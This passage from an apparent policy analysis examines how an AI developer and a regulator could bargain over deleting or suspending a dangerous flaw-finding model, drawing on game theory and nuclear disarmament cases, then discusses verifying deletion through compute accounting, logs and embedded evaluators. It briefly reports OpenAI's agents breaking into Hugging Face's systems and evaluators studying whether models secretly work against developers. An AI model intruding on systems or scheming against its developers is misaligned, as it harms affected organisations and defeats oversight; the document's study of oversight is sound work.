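Sunk costs can't show that a regulator is sincere here, because a regulator that plans to cheat gains more from the deal. A sincere regulator gains 20 from the deletion and loses 10 by providing the assurance, so it would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to win the developer's trust. A regulator that plans to drop the assurance keeps the whole 20, so it would accept a sunk cost of up to 20. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about states, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from reassuring its rivals.

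The developer needs to make a stronger commitment than the regulator. Keeping a secret copy saves the developer 35, so the penalty for doing so must be more than 35 if discovery is certain and more than 70 if discovery is only half likely. A penalty of 12 is enough to keep the regulator honest while breaking its assurance would save it 10, but it is far too small if a shift in power raises that saving to 30.

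The most reassuring step is a foreclosure guarantee, Patell and Guest's term for an action that makes the feared behaviour very difficult or impossible, so the other side no longer has to guess at motives. Completely deleting a model would be such a guarantee for that model. But they point out that outsiders would need to know that the developer's known systems lack the capability and that it has no secret systems. They also note that an AI system without the capability might still help build a successor that has it.

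A regulator has more trouble giving up its own options, because its job is to make and change rules. Patell and Guest cite the economist Thomas Schelling's paradox that a side may be able to restrain its opponent only if it can first tie its own hands. Lutnick kept the freedom to reimpose controls on Anthropic, which was useful to him, but that freedom would seriously weaken an offer to a developer who had to delete something first.

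### Exchanging in small steps

If the two sides could split the bargain into five equal rounds, neither would have to trust the other with everything at once. In each round, the developer would lose 7 by giving up a fifth of the capability, and the regulator would lose 2 by providing a fifth of the assurance. Whoever goes first in a round would risk only its own loss for that round.

The odds that each side needs in any single round stay the same, because 7 is still 70% of the 10 that the developer receives, but the reason to perform changes. If the regulator cheats in the first round, it saves 2, but the developer stops and the regulator loses four more rounds worth a net 2 each, or 8 in total.

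This reasoning fails in the fifth round, when the regulator has nothing more to lose by cheating. A developer that foresees this will refuse to go first in that round. The fourth round then becomes the last, and the same argument applies to it and to each earlier round, so strictly rational sides would never start.

In practice the sides may not know which round is the last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats the unravelling of cooperation from a known last round as a minor worry, because it largely disappears in models where the end date is uncertain. A regulator will probably want something from the same developer when it builds its next model, and other developers will be watching. If honesty in the last round gives the regulator a 30% chance of another deal worth 10, it is worth 3, more than the 2 the regulator could save by cheating. If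 the whole deal were a single exchange, the regulator could save 10 by cheating, and the same chance of another deal would be too small to stop it. Splitting the deal into small steps therefore allows a modest chance of future business to deter cheating.

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), the economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas model two players who repeatedly choose how much to cooperate and can never reduce their level of cooperation. Each player gains from the other's cooperation and loses from its own. Since neither can withdraw cooperation already given, a player can punish cheating only by refusing to cooperate further. Full cooperation at the start is therefore impossible, because it would leave the players with nothing to withhold.

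In the simplest version, the best path to cooperation depends on how much the players value future benefits and how much each gives up by cooperating. Suppose the giver loses 60% of what the other player gains from each unit of cooperation, and both value next year's benefits at 80% of this year's. By Lockwood and Thomas's formula, each player then goes 25% of the way to full cooperation in the first year, 44% by the second and 76% by the fifth. Each step is three-quarters the size of the one before, so they approach full cooperation but never reach it. If they value next year's benefits at 60% of this year's or less, they never cooperate.

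Results are worse if each extra unit of cooperation is more burdensome than the last. In one example, players with the same 80% patience never get beyond 80% of full cooperation. Close to full cooperation, the remaining joint gain is tiny, but a player still saves a lot by going no further. Very patient players lose almost nothing from this, but a company that must show its shareholders results or a minister facing an election may not be so patient.

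Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, and they cite Salant and Woroch's (1992) earlier model of a regulator and a firm. In that model, the regulator can set a price ceiling and the firm makes investments that it cannot undo. The firm's investment approaches the efficient level but never reaches it.

They also found that being able to undo a little of one's cooperation can help players cooperate. It makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes punishment harsher, and in their model the second effect is larger when the reversible part is small. If the players are patient enough, any fixed degree of reversibility allows full cooperation at once. This is a reason to expect suspensions to be easier to agree on than permanent stops, because a developer that suspends a model can restore it if the regulator breaks its word, provided that restoring it is lawful.

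### A set of weights cannot be deleted in fifths

The five equal rounds were a simplification. Since a single copy preserves the whole capability, most of the regulator's gain comes when the developer deletes the last one.

Lockwood and Thomas give a similar example. Part of the benefit arrives smoothly as the players cooperate, but a large part arrives only when they finish. They never finish, however patient they are, because finishing would leave them nothing to withhold. Very patient players have an average payoff approaching 0.5, when they could have had 1.5.

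The sides can still divide the steps that come before deleting the weights. The developer could withdraw the model from users, end internal use, put the weights into storage that it does not control alone, and delete related models, while the regulator delivers part of the assurance after each step. This would build some trust and show whether the regulator keeps its word. But it leaves the most important step until last, when the sides have the least left to gain from cooperating in this deal. If the regulator has already delivered most of the assurance by then, the developer may refuse to finish. If the regulator has held most of it back, the developer faces nearly the same risk as it would have without the earlier steps.

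Powell points out that two states could avoid a war over something physically indivisible by drawing lots, with the same odds as the war but none of the destruction. A developer and a regulator could hold a draw each year with a one-in-five chance of deletion, at an expected loss of 7 to the developer, in return for a fifth of the assurance. But if the developer lost the first draw, it would have to delete a model worth 35 after receiving only 10 in return, so it would have a strong reason to refuse. Powell concludes that the real obstacle in such cases is commitment, since the sides could divide the gains if they could rely on each other to accept the result.

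### Lasting deals take longer to agree

Distrust would be less of a problem if both sides expected to deal with each other for a long time and cared about the future. But the same conditions can delay a deal. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states first choose between two possible agreements, one better for each of them, and then have to keep to it. Caring more about the future makes either agreement easier to enforce. It also makes each state hold out longer for the agreement it prefers, because the advantages of getting it last.

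In Fearon's example, each side loses five times as much from a year without a deal as it would gain from a year on its preferred terms. If both sides discount the future by 10% a year, they take an average of one year to agree in the slowest version of the model. At a discount rate of 5%, his formula gives two years. It gives 20 months if the rate stays at 10% but one side's yearly loss only equals that gain, perhaps because a developer can keep selling its model during the talks.

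The model allows only two possible agreements. When the sides can compromise between them, it is unclear in theory whether patience causes delay. Still, a deletion agreement is about as lasting as an agreement can be, so a developer has good reason to argue over every clause. Anthropic and the Commerce Department took 18 days to reach their deal in June, but that deal was easy to revise, so it is a poor guide to how long a deletion agreement would take.

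Long arguments over terms can even be a good sign, because sides that expect any agreement to be broken have no reason to fight over its details. Fearon expects such sides to sign something vague, discuss how monitoring might work, or not bargain at all.

### A sincere demand or a delaying tactic?

A developer that intends to delete its model and one that never will can both say that they need assurances first. Fearon's argument about announcements that lose the speaker nothing implies that this statement isn't evidence of either intention. A long delay isn't evidence either. In a version of his 1998 model where each side knows only its own losses from waiting, the side that loses least holds out longest, so its delay reliably signals its strength.

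A regulator can learn more from the content of a developer's demand than from the fact that it made one. A developer that fears losing ground to rivals should want a rule that binds them, and it should be able to say which rivals the rule must cover, how long it must last, and what the developer will delete once it is in force. Nobody can meet a demand for certainty that no future government will change the law, so a regulator can treat that demand as a refusal, even if it is sincere.

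The developer's earnings during the talks are another clue to whether it is stalling. Suppose the model is still on sale and earns the developer 3 a month. After five months of talks it has earned 15, as much as the whole deal would bring, so the developer may be happy to talk for years. Agreeing to suspend the model during the talks would end that profit, so a developer that is stalling would be reluctant to do it. Preparations such as moving customers to other products also suggest that the developer intends to stop, while continued investment in the capability suggests that it doesn't.

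The regulator can learn more about whether the developer is sincere by delivering a small part of the assurance, such as the first fifth, at a cost of 2. A sincere developer should respond with a step of its own. If the developer makes a new demand instead, the regulator should check what prompted it. A rival may have since released a similar model, in which case the developer would lose more by deleting its own. If nothing has changed except that the regulator has met the previous demand, the developer is probably stalling.

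Regulators can stall too. An official who keeps asking for more proof of deletion may be unable or unwilling to deliver the assurance the developer wants. The developer can check whether the regulator has drafted the rule for rivals, found the money to enforce it and persuaded the people who must vote for it.

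## What did assurances prove worth in past disarmament bargains?

Nuclear disarmament offers the longest record of states taking steps they could not easily undo in return for promises. South Africa disarmed without asking for promises, but North Korea, Libya, Ukraine and Iran each gave up weapons, or much of the means to make them, after other governments promised them better treatment. All four had reason to regret relying on those promises.

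### Why states keep a way out

Rodgers and Williams (2023) argue in *The Irreversibility Paradox* that arms negotiators have conflicting aims. They want an agreement to last, so they favour steps that the other side can't undo. But each state also wants to keep the ability to respond if its security gets worse, and an irreversible step takes that ability away.

States usually deal with this by reserving a right to withdraw. Many arms treaties let a member leave if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Lutnick similarly kept the right to reimpose controls on Anthropic if circumstances changed.

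Rodgers and Williams compare six agreements:

| Agreement | What it required | How firmly it bound the parties | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No biological weapons | Withdrawal clause; no inspections | Still in force, though the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme |
| INF Treaty (1987) | The US and Soviet Union destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Withdrawal clause; intrusive inspections | The US withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
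| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991) | The US and Soviet Union withdraw or scrap many short-range weapons | Separate pledges with no legal force or inspections | Largely observed for decades; the US now judges Russia's forces inconsistent with them |
| Plutonium agreement (2000) | The US and Russia dispose of surplus weapons plutonium | Disposal that is hard to undo | Russia suspended it in 2016 |
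| New START (2010) | At most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Withdrawal clause, end date, free choice of forces | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran limits enrichment and admits inspectors | Iran keeps some centrifuges | The US withdrew in 2018; Iran then exceeded the limits |

They conclude that more flexible agreements lasted longer. Legislatures accept such agreements more readily, and members can adapt to new conditions without breaking them.

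Six cases can't establish that flexibility makes agreements last. Rodgers and Williams chose them for variety and call the comparison a "first cut", and the agreements differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of flexibility. The INF Treaty required the destruction of a whole class of missiles, yet it stayed in force for 31 years, about twice as long as the more flexible New START, which had the same withdrawal clause. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted longest, but the Soviet Union violated it from the start, so an agreement's survival doesn't prove that its members complied.

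How long an agreement lasts may depend more on whether its members want what they gave up than on how flexible its terms are. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig told Rodgers and Williams that limits on making plutonium for weapons held because neither side needed any more. If he is right, a ban on flaw-finding models would be fragile whatever its exit terms, because attackers and defenders both want such models more every year.

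Rodgers and Williams distinguish between an agreement and the physical steps taken under it. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, and those missiles stayed destroyed after the treaty ended. Similarly, the regulator's promise in a deletion deal can lapse long before the developer has recovered what it deleted.

### North Korea and the half-built reactors

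In the early 1990s North Korea had one small reactor that could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. It was building two larger ones that would have raised the total to around 30. In 1993 its negotiators offered to dismantle all of this in return for Western power reactors and normal relations with the United States. After coming close to war, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

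North Korea froze its reactors first and let international inspectors watch them. In return, an American-led consortium was to supply fuel oil while it built two light-water reactors, a type from which it is hard to take plutonium secretly. North Korea would begin dismantling its old reactors when the first new one was complete and finish when the second was.

The hardest exchange came midway through the deal. American law barred delivering nuclear components until North Korea had satisfied the inspectors about its past activities, but North Korea refused to open two disputed sites until reactor construction was well advanced. The negotiators worked out how much of a reactor the consortium could build without nuclear components, and scheduled the inspections for that point.

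Critics in Congress couldn't see why North Korea wanted nuclear reactors, since coal-fired plants would have been cheaper and quicker to build. Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, argues that the reactors appealed to North Korea because building them would be a lasting commitment. About 70% of the cost of nuclear energy comes from building the reactor, so whoever pays for one has a reason to want it to run for decades. North Korea would have needed foreign fuel and expertise for just as long, and would have risked losing much of its electricity if it went back to making bombs. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence that the project would have meant the United States was "hardwired in".

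On this reading, who paid for the reactors mattered a great deal. North Korea wanted the United States to finance them, but Congress barred American money for them, and the Clinton administration promised to spend no more than $30 million a year on the consortium. South Korea and Japan agreed to bear most of the cost. Construction and oil deliveries both ran late. In 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and had the consortium stop the oil and later the construction. America's allies had spent nearly $2 billion by the end. Lawrence concludes that the American stake existed "more on paper than in steel or concrete", so the new administration could abandon the deal with little political damage.

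Many analysts blame North Korea instead, and see the enrichment programme as proof that it always meant to cheat. Two of the American officials Lawrence interviewed, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, agree that cheating alone ended the deal. Lawrence replies that it would have been odd for North Korea to give up a nearly finished plutonium programme to buy time for a uranium programme that seems to have been dormant until 1997. He thinks North Korea revived enrichment as insurance when American support began to look doubtful. He had no access to North Korea's internal records, so neither account is proven. The Bush administration couldn't see North Korea's motives either, and a regulator that discovers a secret copy of a deleted model would have the same difficulty telling insurance from fraud.

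The deal also didn't fully test Lawrence's theory. The money spent on the half-built reactors was a sunk cost, so it gave no one more to lose by walking away. The stronger ties, such as fuel supply and dependence on the electricity, would have begun only once a reactor was running, and the consortium never finished one.

When the deal collapsed, North Korea removed the inspectors' monitoring equipment within three days. It soon restarted the small reactor, and by the end of June 2003 it had extracted an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium from its stored fuel. But the two larger reactors had decayed beyond repair over eight years. Lawrence estimates that North Korea lost more than 98% of the plutonium capacity it had been building. North Korea could have reversed the freeze in 1995, but by 2002 the freeze had become largely permanent, without North Korea ever having to give everything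 up at once.

### "Complete, verifiable, irreversible"

The Bush administration then went much further and demanded the "complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement" of every North Korean nuclear programme. It insisted that North Korea accept this before receiving any concessions or security guarantees. North Korea called the phrase disgusting and insisted that the two sides trade concessions step by step.

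Zhao (2018), in *Grand Bargain Versus Incremental Approach to Disarm North Korea*, explains why asking for everything at once was unlikely to work. Apart from aid, the United States and its partners offered political promises, which they could reverse overnight even if they were sincere. North Korea was supposed to give up physical capabilities it could not quickly restore. It would have had to trust the other side throughout disarmament and for years afterwards, so it always kept something back. Zhao recommends starting with small, reversible restraints, such as a pause in missile tests in return for fewer military exercises.

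The weakness of small steps is that North Korea could reverse them almost as easily as it took them. In 2007 it agreed to disable three plants at its main nuclear complex, and American officials estimated that restoring all three would take about a year or more. But when talks broke down in 2009, it expelled the inspectors and announced within ten days that it was extracting plutonium again. In 2018 it partly dismantled a missile-engine test site, then rebuilt it in about a week after a failed summit with President Trump in Hanoi. Trump had asked Kim Jong Un in writing at that summit to hand over all his nuclear weapons.

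North Korea had 20 to 30 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 60 today, according to Mint's *How Kim Jong Un gets away with building nukes and ghosting Trump*. In June 2026 its government said that denuclearisation was "terminated irreversibly", AsiaOne's *North Korea says 'denuclearisation' is a matter terminated irreversibly* (2026) reports. The United States, South Korea and Japan still officially seek complete denuclearisation. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has suggested settling for a freeze in return for sanctions relief. Critics say that North Korea would gain the relief and keep its arsenal, according to Vanguard's *US, S/Korea, Japan vow 'complete' N/Korea denuclearization* (2026). A freeze in the 1990s stopped North Korea before it had tested a bomb. Because the arsenal grew during the years spent demanding a permanent stop, a freeze now would leave dozens of warheads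 in place and be worth much less.

### Libya and the limits of a promise

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Within months, Libya let the United States remove its centrifuge parts and weapon designs. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya had done most of what it agreed to do well before it received all the benefits. Högklint, in a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, says delayed rewards and humiliating accounts of the deal discredited it.

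In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and Britain and the United States joined an air campaign against them. Rebels captured and killed him that October. Nobody had promised to protect him from a rebellion, and the nuclear programme he gave up in 2003 had been so far from producing a bomb that it might not have saved him. The two governments had offered better relations, which he got for several years. But an assurance covers only what it specifies, and Libya had nothing left to bargain with when the relationship changed.

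Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya had been tricked into disarming to prepare for an invasion. Zhao counts the fates of Gaddafi and Iraq's Saddam Hussein among the reasons why pressure alone is unlikely to make North Korea disarm. A regulator that treats one developer badly after a deletion could similarly face higher demands from every other developer.

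### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia for dismantling and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum, signed in December 1994, to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996.

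The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine assurances but did not guarantee that anyone would defend it. The signatories had to consult each other if a dispute arose about the promises. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Britain and the United States have since sent Ukraine weapons and money, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

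Keeping the warheads might not have prevented this, and Ukraine gave up less than their number suggests. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, writes in his New Paradigms Forum essay that Ukraine could not have maintained them or used them effectively. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and building an independent force would have been expensive and would have isolated a poor new country.

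Ukraine's partners did deliver the part of the bargain they could hand over at once. Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power stations as compensation for the uranium in the warheads. But *A Theory of Engagement with North Korea* (Lawrence, 2019) points out that a reward the recipient soon uses up reveals little about the giver's long-term intentions. The fuel was useful, but Ukraine could not infer from it what Russia would do 20 years later. Ukraine had only Russia's promise about that, and Russia was the state with the most to gain by breaking it.

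### Iran and the promise of one president

Iran and the United States have disagreed over the order of concessions since at least 2009. Under a plan that Lawrence describes, Iran would have sent 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad, roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further, and received fuel for a research reactor. The Americans wanted all the uranium sent in one shipment. Iran feared that they would then lose interest, and asked for three shipments, each exchanged for finished fuel. The Americans objected that Iran would keep enriching and that its stockpile would never fall far below a bomb's worth.

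Some months later Iran accepted a version in which Turkey would hold the uranium until the fuel arrived. Having a third party hold it solved the problem of who went first, but by then Iran had enriched so much more that it would have kept nearly a bomb's worth even after the shipment. The exchange was no longer worth much, and the Obama administration turned it down.

The nuclear deal of July 2015 also required Iran to take its main steps first. By January 2016 it had sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia, moved about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The United States, Europe and the UN then lifted their nuclear sanctions. A "snapback" provision could restore the UN's sanctions if Iran broke the terms, but Iran had no equivalent way to restore its trade if the United States left the deal. For protection, it had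 the right to stop complying and the centrifuges it had kept.

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified, so he needed nobody's consent. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the deal's limit was 3.67%. Iran could retaliate because most of what it had given up was recoverable. A state that had destroyed every centrifuge would have had to accept the loss or start again.

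In 2021 and 2022, during talks to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later US president would withdraw. American officials answered that President Biden could not bind his successors, and the talks failed. Nobody could have fully met the demand, but it was not simply an excuse for delay, because President Trump had withdrawn from the deal in 2018.

Since then, Iran has asked for assurances earlier in the process. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium by the inspectors' estimate (UA.News' *Iran wants guarantees that talks with the US are serious*), and went to war with Iran in February 2026. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the draft of a June memorandum to end the war required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while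 the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. An American president could restore the sanctions by letting a waiver lapse, but Iran would have needed time and working centrifuges to enrich its uranium again.

Fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire. Yeni Şafak's *Iran FM demands 'credible guarantees' for renewed US talks* reports that by October Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted "credible guarantees" against attack before talks could even restart. In November he said the memorandum was no longer on the table. Asianet Newsable's *Tehran Demands Guarantees Before Any Future Agreements With Washington* reports that he was open to a negotiated solution for the uranium but refused to send it abroad. He had also discussed confidence-building measures with mediators. Trump replied that Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept (Reuters' *Araqchi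 says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026)). When a government breaks one promise, its next bargain may therefore stall before anyone discusses terms.

### South Africa asked for nothing

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six complete bombs when President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them, soon after he took office in 1989. South Africa finished the work in 1991, the year it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and de Klerk told the public in 1993. It did not disarm in exchange for a security promise from another government.

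New Paradigms Forum points out that South Africa gave up its bombs when the Communist threat in the region, which had worried the white minority government for decades, was disappearing and the country was moving towards majority rule. The bombs had lost most of their purpose, and giving them up helped to end the country's isolation. Many observers also suspect that the government didn't want to leave the bombs to its successors.

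South Africa had no commitment problem because it did not need anyone to keep a promise in return. It resembles the developer in the deletion example that sees less than a 5% chance of needing its model again and deletes it without payment. South Africa also kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, under international inspection, so it could have rebuilt them faster than if it had started from nothing.

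South Africa's experience suggests that a regulator may sometimes do better by making a capability less necessary, for example by helping defenders repair their software, than by promising the developer more. This takes time and won't help if the capability remains profitable, and one case can't show that changed conditions are enough.

### Should disarmament be reversible?

Ford's main example of how the option to rearm can help disarmament is the American reductions after the Cold War. The United States retired thousands of weapons but stored some of them intact in case relations with Russia worsened. Without that reserve, he says, it would surely have cut its deployed forces more slowly and might have stopped sooner. He also fears that the United States later let its weapons factories shrink too far, and that Russia and China are building up partly because they know it would struggle to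 respond.

The reserve is a good argument for suspensions. A developer that can keep its weights in secure storage will probably withdraw a model more readily than one that must delete them. The factory argument is weaker, because Russia and China have many other reasons to expand their arsenals, and Ford raises it only as a fear.

The main reply is that one side's insurance is a threat to the other. Rodgers and Williams note that keeping the ability to rearm might preserve peace for a time, since each state would know that the others could follow if it rearmed. But it could also become destabilising, because any sign of one state rearming might set off a race among all of them. Ford himself doubts, as Thomas Schelling did, that a world without nuclear weapons could rely on this kind of deterrence.

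AI developers could face the same race. Suppose three companies withdraw their flaw-finding models but store the weights, and each is allowed to bring its model back if another does. A false rumour that one had done so could bring all three models back within days. A regulator should accept less of this risk, and less risk of theft, when the capability is more dangerous.

### Where the comparison fails

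States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Ukraine could not ask a court to remove Russian troops, and Iran had no practical way to make the United States lift its sanctions again. A company can sue a government in many countries, and a government can sign contracts or pass laws that judges will enforce. Some assurances could therefore be worth more to a developer than these promises were to Ukraine or Iran. But a court can't enforce a promise about companies in another country, so a developer that mainly fears a foreign rival is in a position closer to theirs.

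A developer also has less to lose. Gaddafi lost his life, Ukraine lost territory and many thousands of people, and no payment could have made up for either. Most developers have other products, and money can compensate their shareholders for a deleted model, so a regulator can offer a deposit or an insurance payment. This applies less to a small company with a single model, or to a developer that believes a rival's lead would endanger the whole country.

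Physical differences make the AI bargain harder than the nuclear ones. North Korea's unfinished reactors fell apart during the freeze, so a reversible step became a lasting one. A stored model may become outdated, but it will run as well in eight years as it does today. Ukraine no longer had its warheads once the last of them crossed the border, but a developer that hands over its weights may still have a copy.

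## Can anyone verify that a capability is gone?

How sure a regulator can be that a capability is gone depends on what the developer has promised and how much it lets outsiders see. But no inspection can rule out a copy on a hard drive the inspector doesn't know about.

### Withdrawal and internal use

A regulator can check a public withdrawal by trying to buy access from the developer and from the cloud companies that resell its models. Private access is harder to detect. Officials learned from Anthropic that it had widened access to Mythos. A regulator that lets some customers keep a model therefore needs the developer's customer records.

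If staff keep using a withdrawn model, the company's logs should record their requests, some colleagues will probably know, and some of the company's chips will be busy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which uses the chips as evidence. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

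This suits large training runs, which use enormous amounts of computing, but running a finished model takes far less. Mozilla's set-up for the open-weight model Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, which would be 0.064% of the total at a company with 100,000. Inspectors who could account for 99.9% of that company's chip-hours in a month might still miss a forbidden model that ran the whole time.

Logs are more direct evidence, but the developer writes them, and there are a great many of them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' findings were often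 wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI had invited the researchers in, so inspectors looking for something that managers had hidden would have a harder job.

Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. Regular use of a forbidden model would involve the engineers who keep it running and the researchers who rely on it, and any of them could report it. A single employee who has copied a file is much harder to find this way.

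### Evaluators inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, without publishing details that attackers or competitors could use. OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

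The terms vary a lot. The table combines those reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
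| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI may ask for redaction of confidential evidence; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
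| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of models, for six weeks | OpenAI may ask for redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, especially in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Will publish, though mainly works for OpenAI's researchers |

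None of these evaluators is responsible for confirming that a model is gone. But in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, and a promise to stop using a model would be one of those commitments.

Several of the current terms would be too weak to verify a permanent stop. If a developer's next model regained a forbidden ability before release, the model would still be internal-only, so Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. The pilots last weeks or months, but someone would have to keep checking a permanent stop for years.

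The limits on talking to staff may matter even more. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, added that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer who knew about a hidden copy would have good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

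OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw, since publication could help attackers, but if assessors found a hidden copy, advance notice would give the developer time to move it.

METR's terms at Anthropic are closer to what a regulator would need, and much better than those it accepted in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). But Anthropic chose its own evaluator, and it withholds its models' architecture (the design of their networks) because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture when an assessment requires it.

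### How much can an inspection safely reveal?

Arms negotiators have the same difficulty, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. In the paper's model, one state may secretly arm and another wants to prevent it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned (the security requirement). If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal that depends on inspections, even if it would benefit both.

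The deletion example shows how the transparency requirement works. That bargain was worth a combined 25 to the two sides, so the regulator can offer the developer at most 25 for keeping its word. Suppose the developer could secretly try to rebuild the model each quarter, at a cost of 1 and with a 10% chance of success. Success would leave it 100 better off than if it had been caught and lost the deal. Each attempt is then worth 9 to the developer on average (0.1 × 100, minus 1).

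In Coe and Vaynman's model, everyone notices a successful attempt, so a developer that cheats loses its reward if it succeeds or if it fails and is caught. If inspectors catch a failed attempt with probability τ, the developer's expected loss is 25 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), ignoring a small adjustment for delay. That equals 9 when τ is 0.29, so inspectors need at least a 29% chance of catching each failed attempt to deter cheating. If better methods raise the chance of a successful rebuild to 20%, inspectors need a 70% chance.

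The assumption that everyone notices success is doubtful for AI, because a company could use a rebuilt model privately for months. If only inspectors can expose the rebuilt model, the required chances rise to 36% and 76%. If inspections thorough enough to reach 76% would leak trade secrets worth 30 to the developer, the developer would refuse, because the whole bargain is worth only 25.

Iraq, Coe and Vaynman's first case, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them. In 2002 they concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that the programmes continued, and the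 United States invaded the next year. An AI developer caught hiding one copy of a model would have similar trouble proving any later deletion.

A regulator does not normally compete with the company it inspects, so developers have less to fear from it than Iraq had from the United States. They mainly worry that inspectors will accidentally pass secrets to rivals, or that a government will use what it learns in some other dispute. The second worry is plausible because the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon.

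The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small and quick, looks like permitted work, and happens where many other secrets are kept. Running a flaw-finding model meets all these conditions. It can be done on the same computers as permitted models, and those computers may also hold customers' data and the company's most valuable methods. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. They also point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one secret weapon matters far more to a state whose rival has none.

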